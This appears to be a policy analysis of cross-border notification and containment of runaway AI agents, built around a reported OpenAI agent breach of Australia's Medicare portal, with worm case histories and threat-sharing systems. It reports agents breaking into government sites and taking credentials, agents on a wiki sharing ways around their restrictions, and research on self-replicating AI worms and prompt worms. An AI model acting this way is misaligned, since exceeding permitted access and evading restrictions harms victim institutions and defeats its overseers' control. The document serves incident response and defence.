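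The two sides also differed on which incidents warrant notice. OpenAI's agents had visited the websites of three other Australian agencies. At one, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to get round the access controls. OpenAI judged this to be below its disclosure threshold and told the institute only on 24 September, the day the Medicare breach became public. A security team would probably want to know about a failed attempt, especially as the same agent had sought non-public data from the institute shortly before breaking into the Medicare portal. OpenAI later gave notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

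The seriousness of the breach is still partly unclear. OpenAI has found no sign that the agent reached anyone's medical records, and Albanese said in September that there was no evidence it had affected any individual. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated" in testimony to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. But Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police.

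Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notices and regular updates, and said the company was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI had also restricted its research models' network access and added monitoring so that staff can stop a training run if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. An Anthropic representative told the inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner".

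OpenAI also said it would support a legal duty to report. Australia has not created one yet. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September, but did not release the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The reviewers also proposed options for a failure-to-prevent offence. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations contain no reporting rule or start date.

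### If the two countries had been rivals

Australia and the United States are allies, and the relationship recovered quickly. Five days after he disclosed the breach, Albanese described OpenAI as "very constructive and open". Nobody in Canberra had reason to wonder whether the breach of the Medicare portal was the start of an attack. Even so, a journalist at the New York press conference asked whether a state was behind it.

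Suppose a Chinese laboratory's agent entered an American health agency's website and the laboratory stayed silent for 83 days. American investigators might find the intruder themselves in that time. They would see that it had tried to enter one health agency, broken into another, read internal files, taken credentials and written files to the server. A spy preparing to return could leave the same traces. If the laboratory then emailed a public inbox to explain that this was a training accident, officials in Washington would probably read the email as an excuse. A breach could also threaten much more than statistics. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that when the inquiry asked Kwon whether an OpenAI model could break into water, gas or oil facilities, he replied that it would depend on their security.

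A company also can't give a rival government the assurance it most wants. OpenAI could tell Australia what its researchers had asked the agent to do, but a Chinese laboratory could not credibly promise that no Chinese intelligence service was involved. The Chinese government could at least make that statement and take responsibility for it. When the two countries are rivals, the laboratory would therefore do better to tell its own government at once and have it send the notice, perhaps over the US-China channel for AI incidents. Officials would have to approve the text, however, and some might prefer to say nothing. Engineers at the laboratory and the victim could start exchanging technical details while diplomats drafted the notice.

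### Agents without a known owner

Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (1 October 2026) described attempts to hack US and Canadian government websites. Researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible, though the evidence pointed to agents from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI had by then admitted that its agents had tried to interact with the websites of several US agencies. This admission makes it more likely that OpenAI's agents were involved in the US attempts, but it does not establish whose agents targeted the Canadian sites or whether Google's were involved in either country.

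A victim in this position doesn't know which company to ask. It could send the times and addresses of the attempts to every large AI developer and ask each to search its records, but a developer that finds a match may have no duty to reply. If the companies are in different countries, the victim also can't tell which government to contact.

A week before the Medicare disclosure, China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency, published an article about another case, which Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) summarises. Between May and June, OpenAI agents on test tasks reportedly took over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The ministry complained that the companies involved noticed within weeks but did not promptly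 tell the public, and that similar activity appeared on another site a few months later. It advised operators to immediately stop any agent that exceeds its authority and to preserve the records.

The ministry treated the episode as a failure to control software, and the Global Times summary contains no suggestion that Washington ordered it. This is only mild evidence that Beijing would accept a loss-of-control claim. The victim was a German website, and the story embarrassed an American company, so the ministry had little reason to look for a plot. It might be more suspicious of an American agent inside a Chinese ministry. But Beijing has now publicly endorsed stopping the agent, keeping the records and disclosing quickly, and a rival could ask it to do the same if a Chinese agent escapes control.

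### Whether to believe a loss-of-control claim

The claim that an AI agent acted without orders is sometimes true. OpenAI's agents behaved in ways their operator had not asked for, and the company gained nothing from knowing the price of skin cream in Victoria. But the claim is also convenient for a government caught carrying out an operation it did order. Once investigators have traced the attack to the government's data centre, a flat denial may no longer be plausible. The government can then admit that the agent was its own and deny only that it ordered the attack, which is the part the victim is least able to check.

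However, a government that makes this claim admits that it runs agents capable of breaking into foreign networks and can't reliably control them. Other states might block its companies' AI services, demand inspections or ask for compensation. Its own citizens might ask what else the agents have done. A government whose agents weren't involved would have no reason to say this, and one whose agent did escape might keep quiet. Other states can therefore learn more from the admission than from a denial, though mainly about whose agent it was.

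The timing of a report can help to separate accidents from excuses. Suppose a state's agents enter a rival's network 100 times, half by accident and half on orders. Before the victim notices anything, the state reports 20 of the accidents and falsely reports only one ordered operation as an accident, because reporting an operation gives it away. Then 20 of the 21 early reports are true, or about 95%. The victim finds the other 79 intrusions itself and complains. If the state then claims loss of control in all 30 remaining accidents and in 25 of the 49 remaining ordered operations, only 30 of those 55 claims are true, or about 55%.

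These numbers are assumptions. A government could also undermine the first result by volunteering a report when it expected to be caught within days, or it could confess to a harmless accident to make a later false claim easier to believe. Still, the comparison gives a government whose agent acted without orders a good reason to report it before anyone asks.

The pattern of victims is another clue to whether an agent acted without orders. OpenAI's agents went to Australian health and crime statistics, a German wiki and the websites of American agencies. Those are plausible places for software to look for answers to test questions, but odd targets for American intelligence. If a state's agents escaped only into its rivals' defence ministries, the victims could reasonably stop believing that the escapes were accidental.

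Investigators can also ask to see the agent's instructions. OpenAI's question about skin medicines supports its account if the record is genuine, a condition that applies to usage records generally. But a harmless instruction doesn't prove that a break-in was an accident. An operator can give an agent an innocent task and remove its safeguards in the hope that it will get into a useful system. An operator may also expect a break-in without asking for one, or not care whether one happens.

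### Who is responsible in law

A victim state might accept that nobody ordered the attack and still hold the other state responsible. The main rules on state responsibility are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments often treat them as a guide to existing law, although they are not a treaty. The articles were not written with AI agents in mind, but since an agent is not a person or a public body, lawyers would probably treat it as a tool and ask who was using it.

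| Who ran the agent | When the state is responsible for what the agent did | What a true loss-of-control claim changes |
|---|---|---|
| The armed forces, an intelligence service or another state body | In principle, whenever the body was acting in its official role | Usually little |
| A contractor | If it was using governmental powers that the law gave it, or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Possibly a lot, if the agent went well beyond the job |
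| A private company or person | Only if the state directed or controlled the conduct, or later adopted it as its own | Little, since the state was not responsible for the act to begin with |

A state is responsible for the official acts of its bodies, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. It is unlikely to escape that responsibility by showing that software, rather than a soldier, disobeyed. It might plead force majeure, which covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control, but that plea fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk. An army probably accepts the risk when it connects a poorly restricted AI agent to the internet.

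If the act was an accident, the state may still not have broken a rule, because some breaches, such as coercive interference in another country's affairs, are hard to commit by mistake. Governments also disagree about whether entering a foreign government's computer is unlawful in itself. France has said it can violate sovereignty, while Britain doubts that a separate rule against violating sovereignty exists.

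Contractors are the hardest case. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for abuses by the rebels it supported in Nicaragua only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. If the neighbour's energy ministry hired a company to test the country's own grid and the company's agent strayed across the border, the victim would struggle to show that the ministry controlled what happened there. If the ministry had instead hired the company to map the victim's grid and the agent then opened the breakers, the damage would be much more closely related to the work the ministry ordered, and its claim that it had lost control would carry less weight.

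On OpenAI's account, the Medicare agent belongs in the last row of the table, so the break-in was not an act of the United States. But a state can still be responsible for failing to deal with a danger from private actors, under a duty called due diligence. In the best-known case, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near Corfu in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid them.

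An AI agent acting without orders is a similar hazard, and a government that knows about one has a comparable reason to warn anyone the agent might harm. Some governments, including the United States, doubt that the duty is binding in cyberspace, and the UN norm against knowingly letting others misuse a state's territory is voluntary.

The duty also depends on what the government knows or ought to know. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August, but a company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. This gives governments a perverse incentive to avoid learning about their companies' accidents. If domestic law required AI companies to report runaway agents to the government, the government could no longer plead ignorance when a foreign victim complained.

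A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and repair the harm. The victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make a state comply with its obligations, but only against a state that has broken one. If a private agent caused the damage and its home government promptly warned the victim and helped to stop it, countermeasures against that government would be hard to justify. Prompt notice can therefore protect the sender legally as well as politically.

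### What a useful notice contains

The victim of a runaway agent needs to know what the agent accessed or changed, whether it has stopped, which traces to search for, whom to call and what the operator hasn't established. The table compares these needs with OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

| Item | What the recipient needs | OpenAI's email of 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The systems the agent entered, the times, and what it read, took, changed or left behind | Described the files the agent read and a test file it wrote, but reported no evidence of access to credentials |
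| Status | Whether the agent is still running, and whether copies or access remain | Reported no evidence of continuing access |
| Traces | Addresses, times and file fingerprints that engineers can search for | Offered supporting evidence |
| Contact | A named person who can answer technical questions at any hour | Offered a briefing |
| Unknowns | What the operator hasn't checked, and when it will report again | Listed things the review had found no evidence of |

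"No evidence" can mean that investigators looked carefully and found nothing, or that they haven't looked yet. The sender should say which, because the recipient will react differently to each. If OpenAI had written that it was still checking for credentials, Services Australia could have replaced the credentials as a precaution.

Reporting the agent's status requires similar care. After an operator switches off the model, stolen passwords may remain on another machine, and a program the agent started may keep running without it. A list of what the operator has turned off and how it checked is therefore more useful than "We have stopped the agent."

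Traces can expose how the sender's laboratory is set up or which other networks the agent visited. They may also describe a flaw that the victim hasn't repaired, so anyone who can read the recipient's inbox could use the notice to break in. This is another reason to avoid a public mailbox. The sender can first report only that an AI agent has entered a named system and ask for a secure contact, then describe the flaw once it has one.

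In the power-failure example, the victim sent its first question at 09:15 and asked for an answer by 12:00. If the neighbour finds that one of its own agents was responsible, it might reply:

> **Agent incident, notice 1, sent at 11:50 UTC.** Our state energy laboratory rented the three servers in your message. An AI agent the laboratory was running on them sent the commands that opened your breakers (high confidence). The laboratory reports that it had asked the agent to study our own grid and that nobody told the agent to enter yours. We have not yet verified this. At 11:20 UTC we blocked all traffic from the servers and suspended the agent's accounts. We do not know whether the agent still has access to your networks or has copied itself elsewhere. Please treat both as possible. Our technical team is sending yours the agent's addresses, its connection times and the fingerprints of the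 files it left. The laboratory's engineers are on the technical line now. We are preserving the agent's instructions and logs. We will send an update by 14:00 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new. We reserve our position on legal responsibility.

The neighbour vouches for the facts it has checked and reports the laboratory's explanation as an unverified claim. If that explanation later proves false, the government will not have misled anyone about how much it knew.

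Because the laboratory is a state body, the explanation probably won't free the neighbour from responsibility for the blackout. But it does give the victim's leaders a reason not to expect a second, deliberate attack, which is what they most need to know before they choose a response. If the agent has copied itself to a third country, the neighbour will have to notify that government too.

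## Containing an outbreak that spreads across borders in minutes

For more than 20 years, computer worms have crossed borders faster than governments could discuss them. An AI agent that copies itself into a third country would be a new version of this problem. Four worms and one faulty software update show who has stopped such outbreaks and how much of the work involved governments talking to each other.

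### Slammer

Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched about six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, tracked it partly by recording the traffic that reached unused internet addresses. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Starting from one machine, the number infected after t seconds would be:

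N(t) = 2^(t / 8.5)

That gives about 133 machines after one minute and nearly 18,000 after two. The count reaches 75,000, the minimum number that Slammer infected, after two minutes and 18 seconds. The real worm took longer because its copies competed for bandwidth and kept hitting machines that were already infected. If a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, new infections arrive at a rate proportional to a(1 − a), so growth slows as a approaches 1. Slammer still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

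Slammer spread quickly because it fit into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had to wait for each target to answer, and the number of machines it infected doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, it would have needed ten hours to grow from one machine to 75,000. Two well-prepared governments could have exchanged a question and an answer in five hours, by which time Code Red would have infected fewer than 300 machines, although hardly anyone would have noticed an outbreak that small.

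Network operators responded to Slammer within an hour by blocking the port it used. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that this relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, which was almost over. By then the worm had helped to cancel flights and disable cash machines. They also reported that it knocked out data terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. They concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic. The operators were also lucky that few important services used the port. If Slammer had spread through the port that carries web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

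About 43% of the infected machines were in the United States, 12% in South Korea and 6% in China. The three governments probably could not have told each other anything in ten minutes that would have helped.

### Conficker

Conficker, which researchers first detected on 21 November 2008, gave defenders much more time. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and later through USB sticks as well. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites estimates of 7 million to 15 million infected machines.

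At first, the worm did little except check for instructions. Each day, every infected machine calculated the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could calculate the list too, register one of the names and leave instructions there. But researchers also worked out the formula, so they could register the names first.

For a while, this depended heavily on one small company, Support Intelligence, which was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the company asked for help on 28 January 2009 from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. On 3 February, 74 days after the worm appeared, ICANN's managers met researchers, an FBI representative and the companies that run endings such as .com and .org. The companies agreed to block the names themselves,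 and ICANN considered waiving the rules and fees that hindered this. The volunteers became known as the Conficker Working Group.

China's help was essential because the second version of Conficker also used domain names ending in .cn. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the working group's members had worried about getting that help. The Chinese registry, which has strong ties to the government, agreed quickly once a local holiday was over. It took over domain names that other people already owned without first investigating them. But China collected the traffic from infected machines on its own servers, and attempts to exchange this data with the United States caused friction in the group.

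The malware's author was watching the group's response. Within about a week of the group's public announcement on 12 February, researchers found a version that could receive updates without contacting a listed domain name. From 1 April, the next version generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 top-level domains. The group had less than three weeks to organise registries around the world. Some registries wanted a court order before they would act, and even a one-day delay mattered because the list changed daily. ICANN's contact details for some registries were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. One registry accused ICANN of "threatening" it.

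Machines infected with either of the first two versions tried every name on their daily list, so a single name that the group missed could reach all of those online. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register two names, and more machines received the new version. The new version tried only 500 of its 50,000 names, so one missed name would reach about 1% of machines in a day. But those machines could then pass an update directly to others.

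The Rendon Group found few formal contacts between the researchers and the US government. Researchers separately called people they knew at the FBI, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Police forces from several countries joined the mailing lists but could not or would not formally contribute. This lack of formal ties was a weakness, since the worm had infected British, French and German military computers and some researchers suspected a state was behind it. The worm's first version avoided machines with Ukrainian keyboards, which could have led a nervous defence ministry to a hasty conclusion.

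The group largely kept the author from controlling the infected machines, which was its main aim, but it didn't clean them. A year after the outbreak began, at least five million machines were still infected with one of the first two versions.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began locking files and demanding ransoms at about 07:44 UTC on 12 May 2017. It reached hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services. Microsoft had released the relevant patch two months earlier.

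Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact an unregistered domain name. He registered it at about 15:03 UTC for roughly $11, as he often did to study malicious software. He learned only afterwards that new copies of the worm stopped if they could reach the domain. This accidental "kill switch" took effect seven hours and 19 minutes after the outbreak began, when it was late morning in New York, early enough to spare many American companies. It couldn't unlock files that the worm had already encrypted.

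Hospitals and companies noticed WannaCry first, and national response teams then spread advice, including an unusual warning to leave the kill-switch domain reachable. Companies normally block domains linked to malware, but blocking this one would have allowed the worm to keep running. The EU's cybersecurity agency described the response as the first case of cyber cooperation at EU level.

NotPetya had no such switch. On 27 June 2017 its operators released it through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. It then spread through those companies' internal networks, including to offices abroad. It used the same flaw as WannaCry but also stole passwords, which let it infect patched machines. It brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

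The victims outside Ukraine included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk's staff took more than two hours to disconnect its global network. The company later rebuilt its user directory with a copy from an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the worm reached it.

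A researcher at the security company Cybereason found within hours that creating a file with a particular name protected a machine from NotPetya. Administrators had to create the file on each machine, and for many it was too late. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week later to prevent another attack.

No public account describes a call between governments slowing WannaCry or NotPetya, and more than seven months passed before Western governments named the states behind them. Only the Russian government could have explained how NotPetya worked, but doing so would have amounted to admitting responsibility. A warning from the Ukrainian government in the first hour might have helped more, because foreign companies could have cut their network links to their Ukrainian offices.

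### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then it had reached the 8.5 million or so machines that Microsoft estimates it crashed. That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, more than the Slammer worm infected in total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

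The CrowdStrike crashes could easily have looked like an attack. They hit banks, airports and broadcasters in many countries within the same hour, but caused little trouble in China and Russia, where few organisations used CrowdStrike. A separate failure of Microsoft's cloud service had begun a few hours earlier, which made the cause harder to work out.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said publicly at about 09:45 UTC, just over five and a half hours after the update went out, that the outage was not a cyberattack. By then, even the well-prepared governments in the earlier example would have exchanged a question and a denial. But Kurtz's statement was much easier to believe than a rival government's denial, because administrators could delete the faulty file and see their machines recover. He was also admitting his own company's fault, and its shares fell by about 11% that day.

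Australia's national cyber security coordinator said that afternoon that nothing suggested an attack. But if the crashes had hit a navy during a standoff, its commanders might not have been willing to wait five and a half hours for a company to explain. If a vendor could tell several governments at once, within minutes, that it had sent the file and withdrawn it, that would remove a dangerous uncertainty before anyone had to ask Moscow or Beijing.

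### Who did the containing

| Event | Time to the first broad countermeasure | Who supplied it | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Under an hour | Network operators | Prevent the infections |
| Conficker | About ten weeks | Researchers, registries and ICANN | Clean the infected machines |
| WannaCry | 7 hours 19 minutes | One researcher | Unlock encrypted files |
| NotPetya | None that worked everywhere | Companies disconnected their own networks | Recover lost data |
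| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | The vendor | Restart many of the crashed machines |

The people who contained these outbreaks controlled something the program needed, such as a port, a domain name or an update server. Foreign ministries controlled none of these. Governments helped where they had similar powers, as China had over its registry and the Ukrainian police had over M.E.Doc's servers. State-to-state crisis channels played no visible part, although governments may have exchanged undisclosed messages.

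Five cases can't show that such channels are useless in an outbreak. None of the five occurred during a military confrontation between major powers, when a call might have prevented retaliation even if it did nothing to stop the program.

Governments also can't count on the experts being available. Piscitello says the Conficker effort relied on volunteers and personal trust, and might not have coped with several global incidents at once. Its main mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. ICANN has since created a fast procedure for registries that need to break a contract rule in an emergency, but this doesn't help a researcher who needs a foreign registry to act and has no contact there.

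### If an AI agent runs the worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that devises a separate attack for each machine it encounters. It used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm captured a machine with a suitable GPU, it could install another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their prompts to a machine that had a GPU.

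The researchers released it in 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. It copied itself to an average of 20 machines per trial and took about five days to reach half the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but different copies kept trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 90% of the time, but some machines were much harder to take over than others.

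The worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, using published advice about them. Technical details that a government includes in a warning to help defenders repair a flaw could therefore also help the worm exploit it.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, installed no antivirus software or active firewall, and let every machine reach every other. They also gave the worm tools for copying itself. The worm adapted to different targets, but the experiment didn't test whether it could adapt to defenders trying to stop it. Conficker is still better evidence of that kind of adaptation, although a human author made the changes. An AI worm that could rewrite itself in response to a blocked domain might do so in minutes, while Conficker's author needed days.

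Sceptics doubt that AI models can spread like ordinary worms. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and others said that moving hundreds of gigabytes would create suspicious traffic. This objection is good for the largest models but weaker for small ones. A nine-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. That is 11 million times the size of Slammer's packet, but a 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry it in six minutes. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Page (2026) also found experts divided over how alarming the laboratory worm was.

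Anthropic researchers are studying even smaller hosts. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. They found that small models could do many of the steps needed to spread across devices such as TV boxes, but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026.

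Another kind of worm spreads as text. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates instructions that pass from one AI agent to another during routine interactions and survive restarts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes instructions designed to keep working after an agent summarises them. Defenders can't rely on file fingerprints to find a message whose wording changes as it spreads.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is more limited. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an agent that attackers built to take over AI models left exposed on the internet and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a similar operation. Hijacking models that others have installed would give a worm the computing power it needs without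 having to carry its own model, although hijacking is not the same as self-replication.

The AI worms in the laboratory results spread slowly, which is some good news for crisis channels. If an outbreak doubles every T hours, a delay of d hours multiplies its size by 2^(d/T), as long as most targets are still uninfected. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, and the table uses two days.

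| Doubling time | Growth in 1 hour | Growth in 5 hours | Growth in 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | Outbreak already over | Outbreak already over | Outbreak already over |
| 37 minutes (Code Red) | 3 times | About 280 times | Outbreak already over |
| 2 days (assumed AI worm) | 1% | 7% | 2.4 times |

Even two unprepared governments could exchange messages before such a worm had grown much. But Guan and colleagues warn that this kind of worm will speed up as chips and models improve. An AI agent could also write and release an ordinary fast worm.

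Even after governments had talked, an AI worm would be harder to stop than a conventional one. Patching one flaw would close only one of its routes, and no AI company could cut off a model running on hijacked machines. The worm's dependence on GPUs might be a weakness. If cloud companies in several countries looked for unexplained GPU use and isolated those machines, many of the copies on less powerful machines would have no model to consult. Those copies might find another model, so the companies would need to act at about the same time.

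### What to ask for in the first hour

In the earlier timetable, a well-prepared government needed two hours and 20 minutes to deliver a cleared question. Requests to contain an outbreak therefore have to go directly between response teams, with permission that officials gave in advance.

| Request | Who can carry it out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tell us whether you have the program too, and send a copy | Response team | The reply may reveal which networks it has infected |
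| Take control of a domain, and either block it or keep it reachable | Domain registry | The wrong choice could keep the program running, as with WannaCry |
| Block one port or one kind of traffic | Network operators | Legitimate services may use it too |
| Isolate named servers or GPUs, without wiping them | Hosting and cloud companies | Other customers may lose service |
| Suspend a software update | The vendor | Customers may miss an urgent repair |
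| Keep hospital, emergency and crisis lines open | Network operators | The program may spread through the exceptions |

None of these requests requires the other government to admit anything. The sender should describe the behaviour it wants to stop as well as listing addresses and fingerprints, because an AI worm may change those within hours. The sender should also explain how the recipient can tell whether the measure worked. If the request is to block a port, both teams can watch the traffic fall.

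A state may also want to cut its connections to an infected neighbour, which could look hostile, because a government about to release a worm would have reason to disconnect first to protect itself. The neighbour might see its cross-border links go dark, find that payments and flight bookings no longer work, and conclude that an attack was beginning. If the crisis line used the same cables, the state that disconnected could not use it to explain why. The cut would also disrupt countries that send their traffic through either state.

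The state can reduce this danger by sending its neighbour a short notice of which traffic it is blocking, why, which services stay open and when the block will end unless renewed. The neighbour can't verify the motive, but its engineers can check that only the named traffic has stopped and that the state has treated other infected countries the same way. A six-hour block on one port is much harder to mistake for preparation for war than a complete disconnection with no end date.

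How long a state should wait for its neighbour's agreement depends on how fast the worm spreads. An outbreak that doubles every two days grows by about 1% during an hour's consultation, which is worth accepting to avoid a misunderstanding. Slammer grew 133-fold in a minute. Against a worm that fast, a state would have to block the traffic without waiting for agreement and send the notice at the same moment, using wording that both governments had agreed beforehand.

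## Exchanging machine-readable warnings automatically

Even with agreed wording, a notice can't be acted on until someone reads it. Companies and response teams already exchange many warnings that computers can read and act on without a person. These exchanges are mostly between trusted partners, and the results have been mixed.

### From one network's log to another's firewall

In the power-failure example, suppose the victim's engineers find the address of one of the rented servers at 07:40. They can enter it in a record written in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for describing cyber threats. STIX began as a project of the US Department of Homeland Security. OASIS, an industry standards body, approved the current version in June 2021, according to OASIS (2021). In simplified form, the record might contain:

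| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of record | Indicator |
| Identifier | A unique number that nobody else will use |
| Author | The victim's national response team |
| Created | 07:40 UTC today |
| Pattern to look for | Any connection to or from this server's address |
| Label | Malicious activity |
| Valid | From 07:00 today until 07:00 tomorrow |
| Confidence | 80 out of 100 |
| Handling | Recipients may pass it to their power companies, but may not publish it |

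Every field has a fixed meaning, so nobody has to translate the record. It also contains no accusation.

The engineers' software then sends the record using TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), a set of rules for moving such records between computers. In the system used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), participants run a program that exchanges records with a central server, according to the agency's *How Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Works*. If the recipients' programs check the server every minute, the record reaches them within about a minute of its arrival there.

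According to CISA (2023), the agency removes personal information that is not directly related to the threat before passing a record on. Some submissions take longer because a person reviews them. The record keeps its handling mark, which shows how widely it may be shared. Many teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The mark is only a request, and a recipient's spies could ignore it.

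The American programme also scores records. CISA distinguishes a confidence score, which is the publisher's view of whether the information is correct, from an opinion value, which records whether someone else can corroborate it. A power company could set its firewall to block any address with a confidence score of at least 80 and outside corroboration, and to alert an engineer about the rest.

OODA Loop's *Advancing cybersecurity through automated indicator sharing* (2016) gave an early explanation of why recipients have to make such choices. A sharing system can aim for volume, speed and validation, but "you can only ever get two out of three". The American programme was designed for volume and speed, and left most of the checking to recipients.

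### The American programme's record

The agency started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. It is free and voluntary, and its members include federal agencies, local governments, companies and some foreign governments. The figures below come from the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), and they count both indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking a particular attack.

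| Year | Participants | Records shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

A 2024 inspector general review examined the 93% fall between 2020 and 2022. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes the fall largely to the loss of one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million records. The agency stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into AIS. CISA also stopped promoting the programme in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation didn't know it existed.

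The recovery in 2024 was just as concentrated. One cybersecurity company, which joined in March, supplied 89% of the records open to all participants and 83% of those for federal agencies. If that company leaves, the volume of records could collapse again.

Volume is a poor measure of protection, because a million stale addresses may stop fewer attacks than one fresh one. In an earlier review, DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information. Participants interviewed for the 2025 review called AIS useful, but only ten of the 135 that the inspectors approached gave feedback, and none of the ten was a federal agency. CISA told the inspectors it had no immediate plans to close the programme, which costs about $1 million a month.

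The law that protects companies when they share information could also expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, and Inside Privacy (2026) notes that it also exempts what they share from public-records requests. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for months at a time. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

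A longer renewal has support in both parties. But Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it because he wants the bill to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In early November the House version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year extension and the Senate version did not, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026).

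Michael Daniel, who helped send the 2016 hotline message to Moscow, now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat data. He told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. Sharing by companies matters for a channel between states because Washington can't warn another government about an attack that the victim has kept quiet on its lawyers' advice.

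### Smaller communities

Many European teams share through MISP, free software that began in the Belgian military and whose development Luxembourg's response team now leads. Organisations in a MISP community link their servers and choose how widely to share each record. A bank that receives an indicator can add a "sighting" to report that it has seen it too, or mark it as a false alarm. The software also has lists of common harmless addresses and warns users when an indicator matches one. Members therefore share some of the validation work that AIS left to each recipient. This works best in groups small enough for members to know whose reports are reliable, so it is hard to extend to rivals or strangers.

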